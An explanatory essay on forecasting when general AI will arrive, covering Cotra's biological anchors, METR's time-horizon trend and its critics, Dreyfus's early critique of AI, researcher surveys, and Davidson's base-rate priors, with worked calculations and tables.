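She began with several estimates of how much arithmetic the training would take. Her low anchor was 10²⁴ operations, the number a brain performs in its first billion seconds at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Her high anchor, about 10⁴¹, covered all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons evolved. She gave most of her weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size. In her model, the requirement falls every year as researchers find more efficient algorithms, while chips get cheaper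 and companies spend more. The model's date is the year in which the largest affordable training run meets the requirement. Her median estimate for that year was about 2050.

A simplified version shows how much one input can matter. Suppose the requirement is a billion times what anyone can afford today, which is 30 doublings. Cotra assumed that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two and a half years or so, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years. If spending doubles every two years, the gap closes by

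0.4 (chips) + 0.4 (algorithms) + 0.5 (spending) = 1.3 doublings per year

and the wait is 23 years. The study she relied on for algorithms, which looked at image recognition, had found a halving time of 16 months. With that figure the wait is 18 years. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the requirement for language models had been halving about every eight months, which brings the wait down to 12 and a half.

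The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model in 2026. His audit, also available as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), credits Cotra with foreseeing the power of scaling and the AI boom, but blames the forecast's late date on her estimate of algorithmic progress. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, he defended that estimate because only one study of the subject existed when she wrote, and he called her other inputs more or less correct. He argued that the forecast would have been far too late even if she had rounded the study's figure up instead of down. He bases this judgement on how quickly AI has advanced since, because nobody can check the date itself yet.

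One of his readers was less forgiving. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040, and she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, and less to events. She gave about five reasons, none of which was simply that algorithms were improving faster. The reader concluded that the model had many adjustable parts and that social pressure could have pushed them towards a respectable answer. That suspicion is hard to test, but the model was certainly adjustable, since its two extreme anchors are 56 doublings apart, or 43 years at 1.3 doublings a year.

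Another diagnosis is that the model ignored the help that AI would give to AI research before becoming transformative. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the funder for centring its views on a 30-year median. One respondent agreed that the median had been too long, but mainly because of this omission. There is now some evidence of such help. The evaluation organisation METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), found capabilities improving at about twice their earlier pace. METR put the true factor between 1.3 and 3, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. But the comparison period ran until October 2025, so the speed-up is recent and can't account for much of what the model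 missed before then, which Alexander's explanation fits better.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR also produces the trend that people now cite most often. This trend directly measures what AI systems can do, whereas Moravec and Cotra measured what goes into them.

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from picking out a file of a certain type, which takes a few seconds, to projects that take a skilled person a day or more. They timed professionals on most of them and estimated the rest. Then they ran each AI system on each task about eight times and fitted a curve:

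P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the system's time horizon, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the system completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, and the system itself may need only minutes.

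The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Across all the systems, it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. Assuming a factor of five, o3 would complete a 22-minute task 80% of the time and, based on the fitted curve, would have about a one-in-eight chance of completing an 18-hour task.

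Employers pay for hours of skilled work, so a threshold is easier to discuss in hours than in loss. Kwa and colleagues set theirs at 167 hours, a working month, and extrapolated that AI would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### From 27 hours to a month

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public systems at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working month is then

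log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

away. At 3.6 months each, the horizon reaches a month after about nine months, in the late summer of 2027. If growth falls back to seven months per doubling, it takes 18 months, until about June 2028. Even the slow version arrives near the beginning of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave.

Other thresholds move the date, as the table shows. It assumes that the 80% horizon is still five times shorter than the 50% one.

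| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Working month, 80% success | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Working year, 80% success | 8.5 | 31 months | 60 months |

The 27-hour figure is not directly comparable with those on the 2025 chart because METR has changed the tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, so there were fewer and fewer that the best systems failed. METR first moved to a set of 228 tasks. The November update then added much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The increase from o3's 110 minutes in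 April 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 gives a doubling time of about five months. The change of tasks may partly explain why this differs from 3.6 months.

Cotra, who now works at METR, ran into the same difficulty. In January 2026 she guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new Anthropic system had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first guess, but METR measured it on harder tasks than the ones she was guessing about, so it isn't clear which guess was better. The March measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

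The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for errors in the human times, including those for tasks that nobody had finished. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That shift is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it would move the date when the horizon reaches a working month by only about four months. A more serious worry, which the analysis could not test, is that METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks. That could also distort the growth rate.

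### How long can it last?

Every exponential trend ends, usually because something it depends on runs out. Time horizons have grown while companies spent rapidly increasing sums on chips, and spending can't keep growing at that rate for long without taking up most of the economy. If investors lose confidence sooner, the trend could slow well before general AI is developed.

Optimists reply that people are bad at predicting when a trend will stop. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that although all trends stop eventually, predictions that they will stop have a much worse record than predictions that they will continue. In AI, simple extrapolation has matched or beaten human forecasters on some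 questions.

There has already been one good test. Horizons began to grow faster in 2024, plausibly because companies had started using much more reinforcement learning, in which a system tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Reinforcement learning had begun as a small share of training costs, so companies could increase it quickly for a while. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes making a forecast in early 2025 that was midway between the fast and slow trends and proved too low. By November 2026 METR's measurements had not shown a slowdown, although the prediction also covers 2027.

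METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and data during its visit to Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR saw nothing likely to stop progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

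All this matters more the further ahead the forecaster looks. Extending a seven-year trend by nine months requires only a modest assumption. But at the slower pace, the trend has to continue for five more years before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year with 80% success, and that forecast depends on chips not yet ordered and methods not yet tried.

### Where to put the line

The threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, is arbitrary. Nothing in the data suggests that a system becomes general when it passes that point, and one could argue for a shorter threshold or a much longer one.

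Cotra argues that, at least in software, the difference between a month-long task and a year-long one matters less than it seems if AI systems can divide up long projects even moderately well. Debugging one program can't be usefully shared out, but a year-long project is usually a collection of jobs that take a few weeks each. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might act as managers and split projects of any size into tasks for the rest. She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might itself take two months.

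The usual reply to the charge that the threshold is arbitrary is that fast growth makes the choice of threshold matter less. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a threshold 100 times too low makes the predicted date only two years too early. With a doubling time of seven months, the error is nearly four years, and at the pace of Moore's law it is over a decade. This reply assumes that the trend continues through the extra doublings.

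*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the deeper objection that no existing measure of AI has a meaningful scale. Nobody has shown that each extra hour of time horizon, or each doubling, adds the same amount of ability, the way each degree on a thermometer adds the same amount of heat. Lewis points out that if hours measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which took the horizon from about 5 hours to 12, would be a bigger advance than everything before it. Yet other indices of the same systems show roughly linear progress.

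Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found direct evidence of unevenness. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took 30. A system's time horizon could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They didn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

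The date when the horizon reaches 167 hours doesn't depend on whether one plots hours, doublings or anything else. But the forecaster got September 2027 by drawing a straight line through doublings, and if doublings aren't equal steps in difficulty, she has less reason to expect the line to stay straight. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly evenly with doublings beyond 30 minutes, which gives some support for extending the line, but their data stop well short of 167 hours.

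### Tidy tasks and real work

METR can use only tasks that it can score, which for most of its history meant tasks that a program could score automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other ways the tasks differ from ordinary work, and METR acknowledges them. The tasks don't involve interacting with anyone else, they rarely require the system to conserve scarce resources, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

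Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while one is working. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. The researchers also tested AI on a small set of real repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these repairs as the code's maintainers, and AI performed about as the contractors' times would predict. So a task that METR rates at a day may take someone who knows the code an hour or two.

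Much better evidence from real work appeared in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Google published how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam calculated that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks lasting only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend and a general index of AI ability were 33 and 41 times higher.

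If the gap stays at a factor of 33, it amounts to a delay of five doublings, which is 18 months at the recent pace and about three years at the older one. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, adding a fixed delay to the trend will not correct it.

Longer tasks at the same company show a different pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so their horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. This is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Both findings could hold if agents are getting better at long tasks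 while failing at a persistent share of short ones. Staff also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may have become better at choosing.

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. The OpenAI agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models. The acceleration since 2024 may be similarly uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Some of METR's November tests called for judgement, including one in which AI systems designed new evaluations for its researchers. The staff considered none of these evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. A forecaster who expects the trend to lead to general AI has to assume that AI will improve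 at such work as it has at measurable work, much as earlier researchers assumed that simple systems would grow into general ones.

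## The case that current methods will not reach general AI

During AI's first decade, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that simple systems grow into general ones. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which hired Dreyfus through him to assess the work of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the field to alchemy. The alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this early success kept them trying to turn lead into gold for several hundred years.

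Dreyfus accepted that intelligent machines might be possible. He saw every reason to suppose that the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, so people ought to be able to build something that works the same way. But he denied that they could build an intelligent machine by programming digital computers.

### What Dreyfus thought programs lacked

Chess programs of the time worked mainly by what Dreyfus called "counting out", or going through the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead for each player produces 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. Yet Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions. Simon quoted one player who, thinking aloud, first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and only then started counting out. Dreyfus argued that the player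 had noticed the rook through a marginal awareness of the whole board, which he called fringe consciousness, and that no program had anything like it.

He thought programs lacked two other human abilities. The first is telling the essential features of a problem from the inessential ones. Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning program for logic puzzles relied on this distinction, but they had sorted its twelve operations into essential and inessential ones themselves. If they had left the sorting to another program, that program would have needed its own way of telling what mattered, and so on without end. The second is tolerating ambiguity. The words in a sentence depend on each other for their meaning, so a machine that has to know what the surrounding words mean before it can interpret any one of them will get stuck. A person leaves the meanings vague until a decision requires more precision.

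These gaps also matter outside puzzles, for example in betting on horses. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but now and then it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Nobody can list every fact of this kind in advance, and a program that checked a long enough list would never finish. A person ignores nearly all of these facts without checking them and can still notice the one that matters.

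Dreyfus used these gaps to explain why AI kept succeeding early and then stalling. Researchers naturally began with tasks that need only association or counting out, then applied the same methods to tasks that need the other abilities. In machine translation, for example, they soon had a working mechanical dictionary. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years and mainly learned how complicated language is. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958, and in 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice.

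### The first-step fallacy

Two of the field's leaders, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Critics later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from a simple system's success that continuing with the same approach will lead to a general one.

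The tree is a good example because the climber's progress is real. Every branch brings him closer to the moon, and a graph of his height would rise steadily until he reached the top. The graph would not show in advance that the climb was going to end, and the same worry applies to any trend in AI performance. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where the first fallacy she lists is the idea that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

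But some first steps do lead to further progress. In the 1950s, according to MIT Technology Review, people hailed an early neural network called the perceptron as a first step toward human-level machine intelligence. That claim looked like a clear example of the fallacy in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks of this kind cannot perform certain tasks.

The simplest example takes a few lines. A perceptron with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, outputs 1 if

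*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* > *t*

and 0 otherwise. Training can set the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t* to anything. Suppose we want an output of 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Then each weight must be greater than *t*, and *t* can't be negative, because two zeros must give 0. But in that case the two weights together are also greater than *t*, so the perceptron outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. More training won't help, though adding a second layer of units solves the problem easily.

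Minsky and Papert suspected that networks with more layers would disappoint too. Funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites, and by the 1980s most of the field considered them a dead end. The proof was correct, but it covered only networks with one layer of adjustable weights. People who took it as a verdict on all neural networks made the first-step fallacy in reverse, by assuming that more complicated systems of the same kind would share a simple system's limits. The systems of 2026 descend from the perceptron, so the enthusiasts of the 1950s had a better claim to have taken a first step than almost anyone thought in 1980.

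### How well Dreyfus's case has held up

Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus the most substantive of the early critics and guesses, without much confidence, that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time. *AI prediction case study 2* describes a "partial vindication" of Dreyfus. It adds that computer scientists in 1965 had many good reasons to ignore an outsider like him, but should at least have become less certain.

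The vindication is partial because Dreyfus made some definite claims about what digital computers would never do well. He divided intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | What he expected of digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Success | Success |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Success | Researchers solved draughts completely in 2007 |
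| Complex formal | Chess, go, hard theorems | Success only to a small extent | Machines beat the best players at chess in 1997 and at go in 2016, and have since settled famous open problems in mathematics |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | Failure | Neural networks running on digital computers do all three |

Dreyfus was wrong about chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining some 200 million positions a second, so a machine didn't need the ability people rely on to spot promising moves. This kind of search works much less well in go, and machines beat the best players only after DeepMind combined it with neural networks that pick out promising moves, which is quite close to the ability Dreyfus said was missing.

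Dreyfus's larger mistake was to consider only two ways a digital computer could match a brain. It could follow explicit rules, or it could solve the equations that describe the brain's physics, and he dismissed the second because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. A trained neural network does neither and instead learns from examples, which is how Dreyfus himself had observed that people learn non-formal activities. Papert had criticized this kind of reasoning in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing Dreyfus of treating his inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think that none existed.

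Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written programs, but he overstated his case when he extended it to everything a digital computer could run. In a later essay, he and his brother drew a better distinction, between a school that manipulated symbols and one that simulated neurons.

A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* objects that Dreyfus deserves little credit, because someone who always predicts failure will be right whenever failure is common. This is a fair test of a critic, but Dreyfus does reasonably well on it. He expected further progress on simple formal problems, and he predicted that a chess player who could use a machine to count through possible moves would be formidable.

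### The same argument about neural networks

Critics once focused on hand-written programs, but most now focus on neural networks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jacob Browning, who wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. They want machines to learn from the world as well as from language. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks researchers will need to bring back symbolic reasoning, an older approach to AI that uses explicit rules and facts. LeCun and Marcus both accept that general AI is possible, and LeCun expected it to take "years, maybe decades".

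A survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, found similar doubts among many researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI.

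Under that wording, respondents were judging only whether scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. A researcher who expected general AI by 2030 from present models plus one new idea would therefore belong with the 76%, as would one who expected it in 2200.

Several outlets omitted one or both parts. The headline of Ticong (2025), *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, reported that 76% of AI researchers considered general AI an "unrealistic goal", although the article adds "with the existing transformer-based AI technologies". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented doubt that current methods would be enough as a claim that they are the wrong path. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gave the figure correctly in the text, but its headline mentioned only language models, and the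 question covered every current approach.

The figure may also rest on fewer than 475 people. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer, and about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodiment, meaning AI with a physical body. Among those who chose reasoning, 61.8%, apparently about 160 people, thought that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic. Their answers are hard to interpret because nobody has a way to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. Language models now write and run programs and use proof-checking software, which a supporter of Marcus could count as symbolic reasoning and an opponent as a neural network using a tool.

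### What has happened to the missing abilities

Critics usually support their doubts by listing abilities that current systems lack. Brookings, citing AAAI's report, lists long-term planning, generalisation beyond the training data, continual learning, memory, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists planning, generalisation, continual learning, data efficiency, learning from video and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of these six problems.

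That claim is now clearly wrong about planning. By METR's measurements, the best systems now finish some software projects that take a skilled person several days. Those projects require dividing the work into parts and keeping track of them.

Generalisation is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know exactly what companies put in the training data. But the recent results in mathematics are good evidence that AI systems can go beyond their training in at least one field, because the problems were unsolved and there was no solution to copy. GPT-6 Astra's score in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that AI systems can generalise. Neither result shows much about work that depends on judgement.

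Language models still lack continual learning. A person who starts a new job gets better at it for months, but a language model's parameters don't change while it works, so when a task ends it keeps only what it or someone else has written down. *Continual Learning* argued in 2025 that progress on long-term memory was effectively zero, and that this made it impossible to predict when general AI would arrive.

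It is less clear how much this gap matters for intellectual work, since good notes can partly make up for it. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapter that preserved Astra's reasoning between requests closed nearly all of Astra's shortfall. But the test doesn't last for months, and nobody has shown that notes can replace the skill a lawyer picks up in her first two years.

AI has barely narrowed the gap with people in data efficiency. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while companies train leading language models on more than ten trillion, or about 100,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, since she also learns from what she sees and touches. The gap matters most for work on which there is little data, because where data are plentiful, a company can pay for more training.

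Reliability has improved a lot but is still a problem. As Naam calculated, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on very short tasks, and few employers would tolerate a person who failed at one task in five.

The physical world matters to this case only if a machine needs a body to become good at intellectual work. The embodiment chapter of AAAI's report argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge readers already share, and that an agent can get this common sense only by interacting with the world. But it also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, which is a large part of common sense.

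### When a failed prediction refutes an argument

Some claims about what AI cannot do have quickly become outdated. In a 2017 column carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, Marcus wrote that nobody had designed a machine that could read reliably at the level of a sixth grader, which is no longer true. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report by a panel of experts, suggested that the dominance of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might be coming to an end. Deep learning has since become far more dominant. VentureBeat published *Why AI can't solve unknown problems*, but AI has since solved problems that were unknown in every sense. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing a technician's work, succeeding at most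 of the jobs that staff gave them in monitoring training runs.

LeCun and Browning's claim is harder to judge. Companies now train their leading systems on images as well as text, and use reinforcement learning, so the success of these systems doesn't contradict a claim about systems trained on language alone.

An argument that AI will fail at a task usually has two premises. The first is that the method lacks some ability that more of the same won't supply, and the second is that the task requires this ability. If a machine then does the task, either a premise is false or someone has changed the method. Chess turned out not to require fringe consciousness. In translation, researchers changed the method, so their success refuted Dreyfus's prediction about digital computers but not his argument against hand-written rules.

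Both replies weaken the critic's case. If machines keep doing tasks without the ability that was supposed to be essential, that ability matters less for general AI, which is defined by the work a machine can do. If every new idea counts as a change of method, the claim that current methods will not reach general AI cannot be refuted, but it is also compatible with general AI arriving next year. The critic therefore has to say in advance which changes would count. Adding reinforcement learning to a language model is a borderline case, so it is hard to say whether the 76% have been proved wrong about anything yet.

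How far a failed prediction should lower your credence depends on how improbable the argument made the success. Suppose you give a credence of 0.5 to the theory that neural networks can't really generalise. If the theory is true, the chance that they will do a certain hard task within two years is 0.3, and if it is false, the chance is 0.8. When they do it, your credence in the theory falls to

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

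After three such successes it is 0.05, if the successes are independent. They usually aren't, because a single advance in training can produce all three, so the update should be smaller. A theory too vague to make success improbable is not weakened by a success, but it also gave no reason to expect failure.

A list of abilities that machines lack has a related weakness. Critics remove abilities once machines acquire them, so an up-to-date list contains only unsolved problems however fast the field is moving. It is more useful to ask how quickly problems leave the list and whether those that remain have anything in common. Several do, including continual learning and data efficiency, which both concern learning from little new experience. Scaling has helped with this much less than with planning or mathematics.

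A commenter on *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* proposes forecasting each missing ability separately, and guesses that most people who did so would expect general AI later. If five abilities are all necessary, and each has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, the chance of getting all five depends on how they are related. It is about 3% if they are independent, and 50% if one discovery would deliver them all. Planning and mathematics have improved largely together since 2024, through reinforcement learning, so 3% is probably much too low. But continual learning has not advanced comparably, so there is little reason to expect one discovery to deliver every missing ability.

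## The case for starting from base rates

Forecasting each missing ability separately requires detailed judgements about AI on which experts disagree widely. Some forecasters therefore start with the outside view. They ask how often comparable ambitions have succeeded, then look at the details of AI.

An experience of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman shows why forecasts should start from base rates. He was working with a team on a school textbook, and everyone guessed that they would finish in about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this, yet he had also guessed about two years. The book took another eight years.

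A researcher with a promising design for general AI may be making the same mistake. She can see the steps in her plan, but not which of them will go wrong. A base rate reflects what went wrong for other people, even if nobody can say which of those problems she will face.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *N* sunrises in *N* days, the probability of another is then

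(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

After three sunrises in three days, the rule gives a probability of 4/5 that the sun will rise the next day, which is more sensible than certainty. An easy way to remember the rule is to imagine two extra days before the count began, one with a sunrise and one without, and then take the fraction of all the days on which the sun rose.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to general AI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Instead of sunrises, he counted years in which nobody built general AI, starting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and had 64 by 2020. The rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

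Davidson didn't believe this result. Before any failures, the rule gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. These odds are more optimistic than even the Dartmouth proposal, and some of that initial optimism carries over into the 20% figure. The rule also gives different answers for the same project depending on how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

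### A more modest first year

Davidson kept the assumption that every year has the same unknown chance of success, but replaced the initial 50% with a figure based on the history of other projects. He called the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability you hold before considering some body of evidence, and this one is semi-informative because it uses facts about technology in general but none about how AI works.

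He looked at four reference classes:

| Reference class | Davidson's evidence | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | About 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading |
| High-impact technologies that fields are trying to build now | Only a few can plausibly arrive in one decade | Below 1/100 |
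| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The share that mathematicians resolve each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson thought the first class was the most relevant, but all 11 of his examples are successes. If historians forget the fields that never reached their goal, the true completion time is longer than 75 years, so he lowered his estimate. He had the best data for the mathematical conjectures but was least confident that they resemble general AI.

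He settled on a first-year chance of 1/300 as his central figure, with a preferred range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The central figure implies a 25% chance of success within a century of starting and a 50% chance within 299 years. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought someone else could reasonably arrive at a figure three times higher or lower.

### The next ten years

The update works as it did for the sun. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*a*, pretend that you have already seen *a* years, one of them a success. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*a* + *n*). To find the chance that the next *m* years all fail, multiply the chances of failure:

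(*a* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *n*) × (*a* + *n*)/(*a* + *n* + 1) × … × (*a* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*a* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*a* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *n* + *m* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

P(success within *m* years) = *m* / (*a* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Suppose nobody has built general AI by the end of 2026, making 70 failed years since 1956. With *a* = 300, the chance of success from 2027 to 2036 is 10/379, or about 2.6%. With Laplace's *a* = 2, it is 10/81, or about 12%.

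It helps to compare these figures with the ones that the same person would have given in 1956 for the first ten years of research:

| First-year chance | First ten years | 2027 to 2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

In the 1/300 row, seventy years of failure hardly change the estimate. Someone who expected the work to take centuries shouldn't be surprised that it has taken decades, so the 2.6% comes almost entirely from the prior. Failure makes a big difference only for someone who started with Laplace's very optimistic prior.

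This weakens the common argument that general AI is very unlikely to arrive soon because people have tried and failed to build it for 70 years. Davidson concluded that the failures alone could not justify a probability much below 5% for general AI by 2036. Anyone who went lower was relying mainly on a belief that the problem was extremely hard, which they could have held before the research began. The failures are also only weak evidence that general AI is impossible. If you had put the probability that it was impossible at 20% in 1956, and otherwise used the 1/300 prior, you should have raised that probability to only 23% by 2020.

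### When to start and what to count

The formula also requires a starting year. Davidson tried 1945, when engineers built the first digital computer, and 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a brain has. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the probability as of 2020 of success by 2036 was 4.1% starting from 1945 and 4.8% starting from 2000.

A more extreme start date is 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to avoid work. That adds nearly 7,000 years of failure and lowers the probability to 0.2%. But a Bronze Age year had much less invention than a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by an estimate of its technological progress, all the years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the probability went back up to 3.1%.

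The definition of a trial matters more. A year in which a few dozen people study AI surely offers less chance of success than one in which tens of thousands do, so Davidson also counted a trial each time the total amount of AI research ever done grew by 1%. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research as a whole, so AI was accumulating trials unusually fast. Counting trials this way raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting a trial each time the largest training run grew by 1% raised it to 15%, partly because he gave some weight to a later start.

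He then averaged over these versions, with a 10% initial weight on general AI being impossible. He estimated an 8% chance of general AI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He also calculated that the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if general AI had not arrived by 2025, which is the figure that applies now if it is still to come.

The assumption that research works like a series of lottery tickets is false. Nobody could have built general AI in 1957, however lucky they were, because they lacked the computers and most of the ideas. Davidson tested how much this matters by supposing that general AI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25%, so lowering the probability for the early decades raised it for later ones. His estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to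 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Correcting the assumption changes the result less than choosing a different reference class would.

### What the number leaves out

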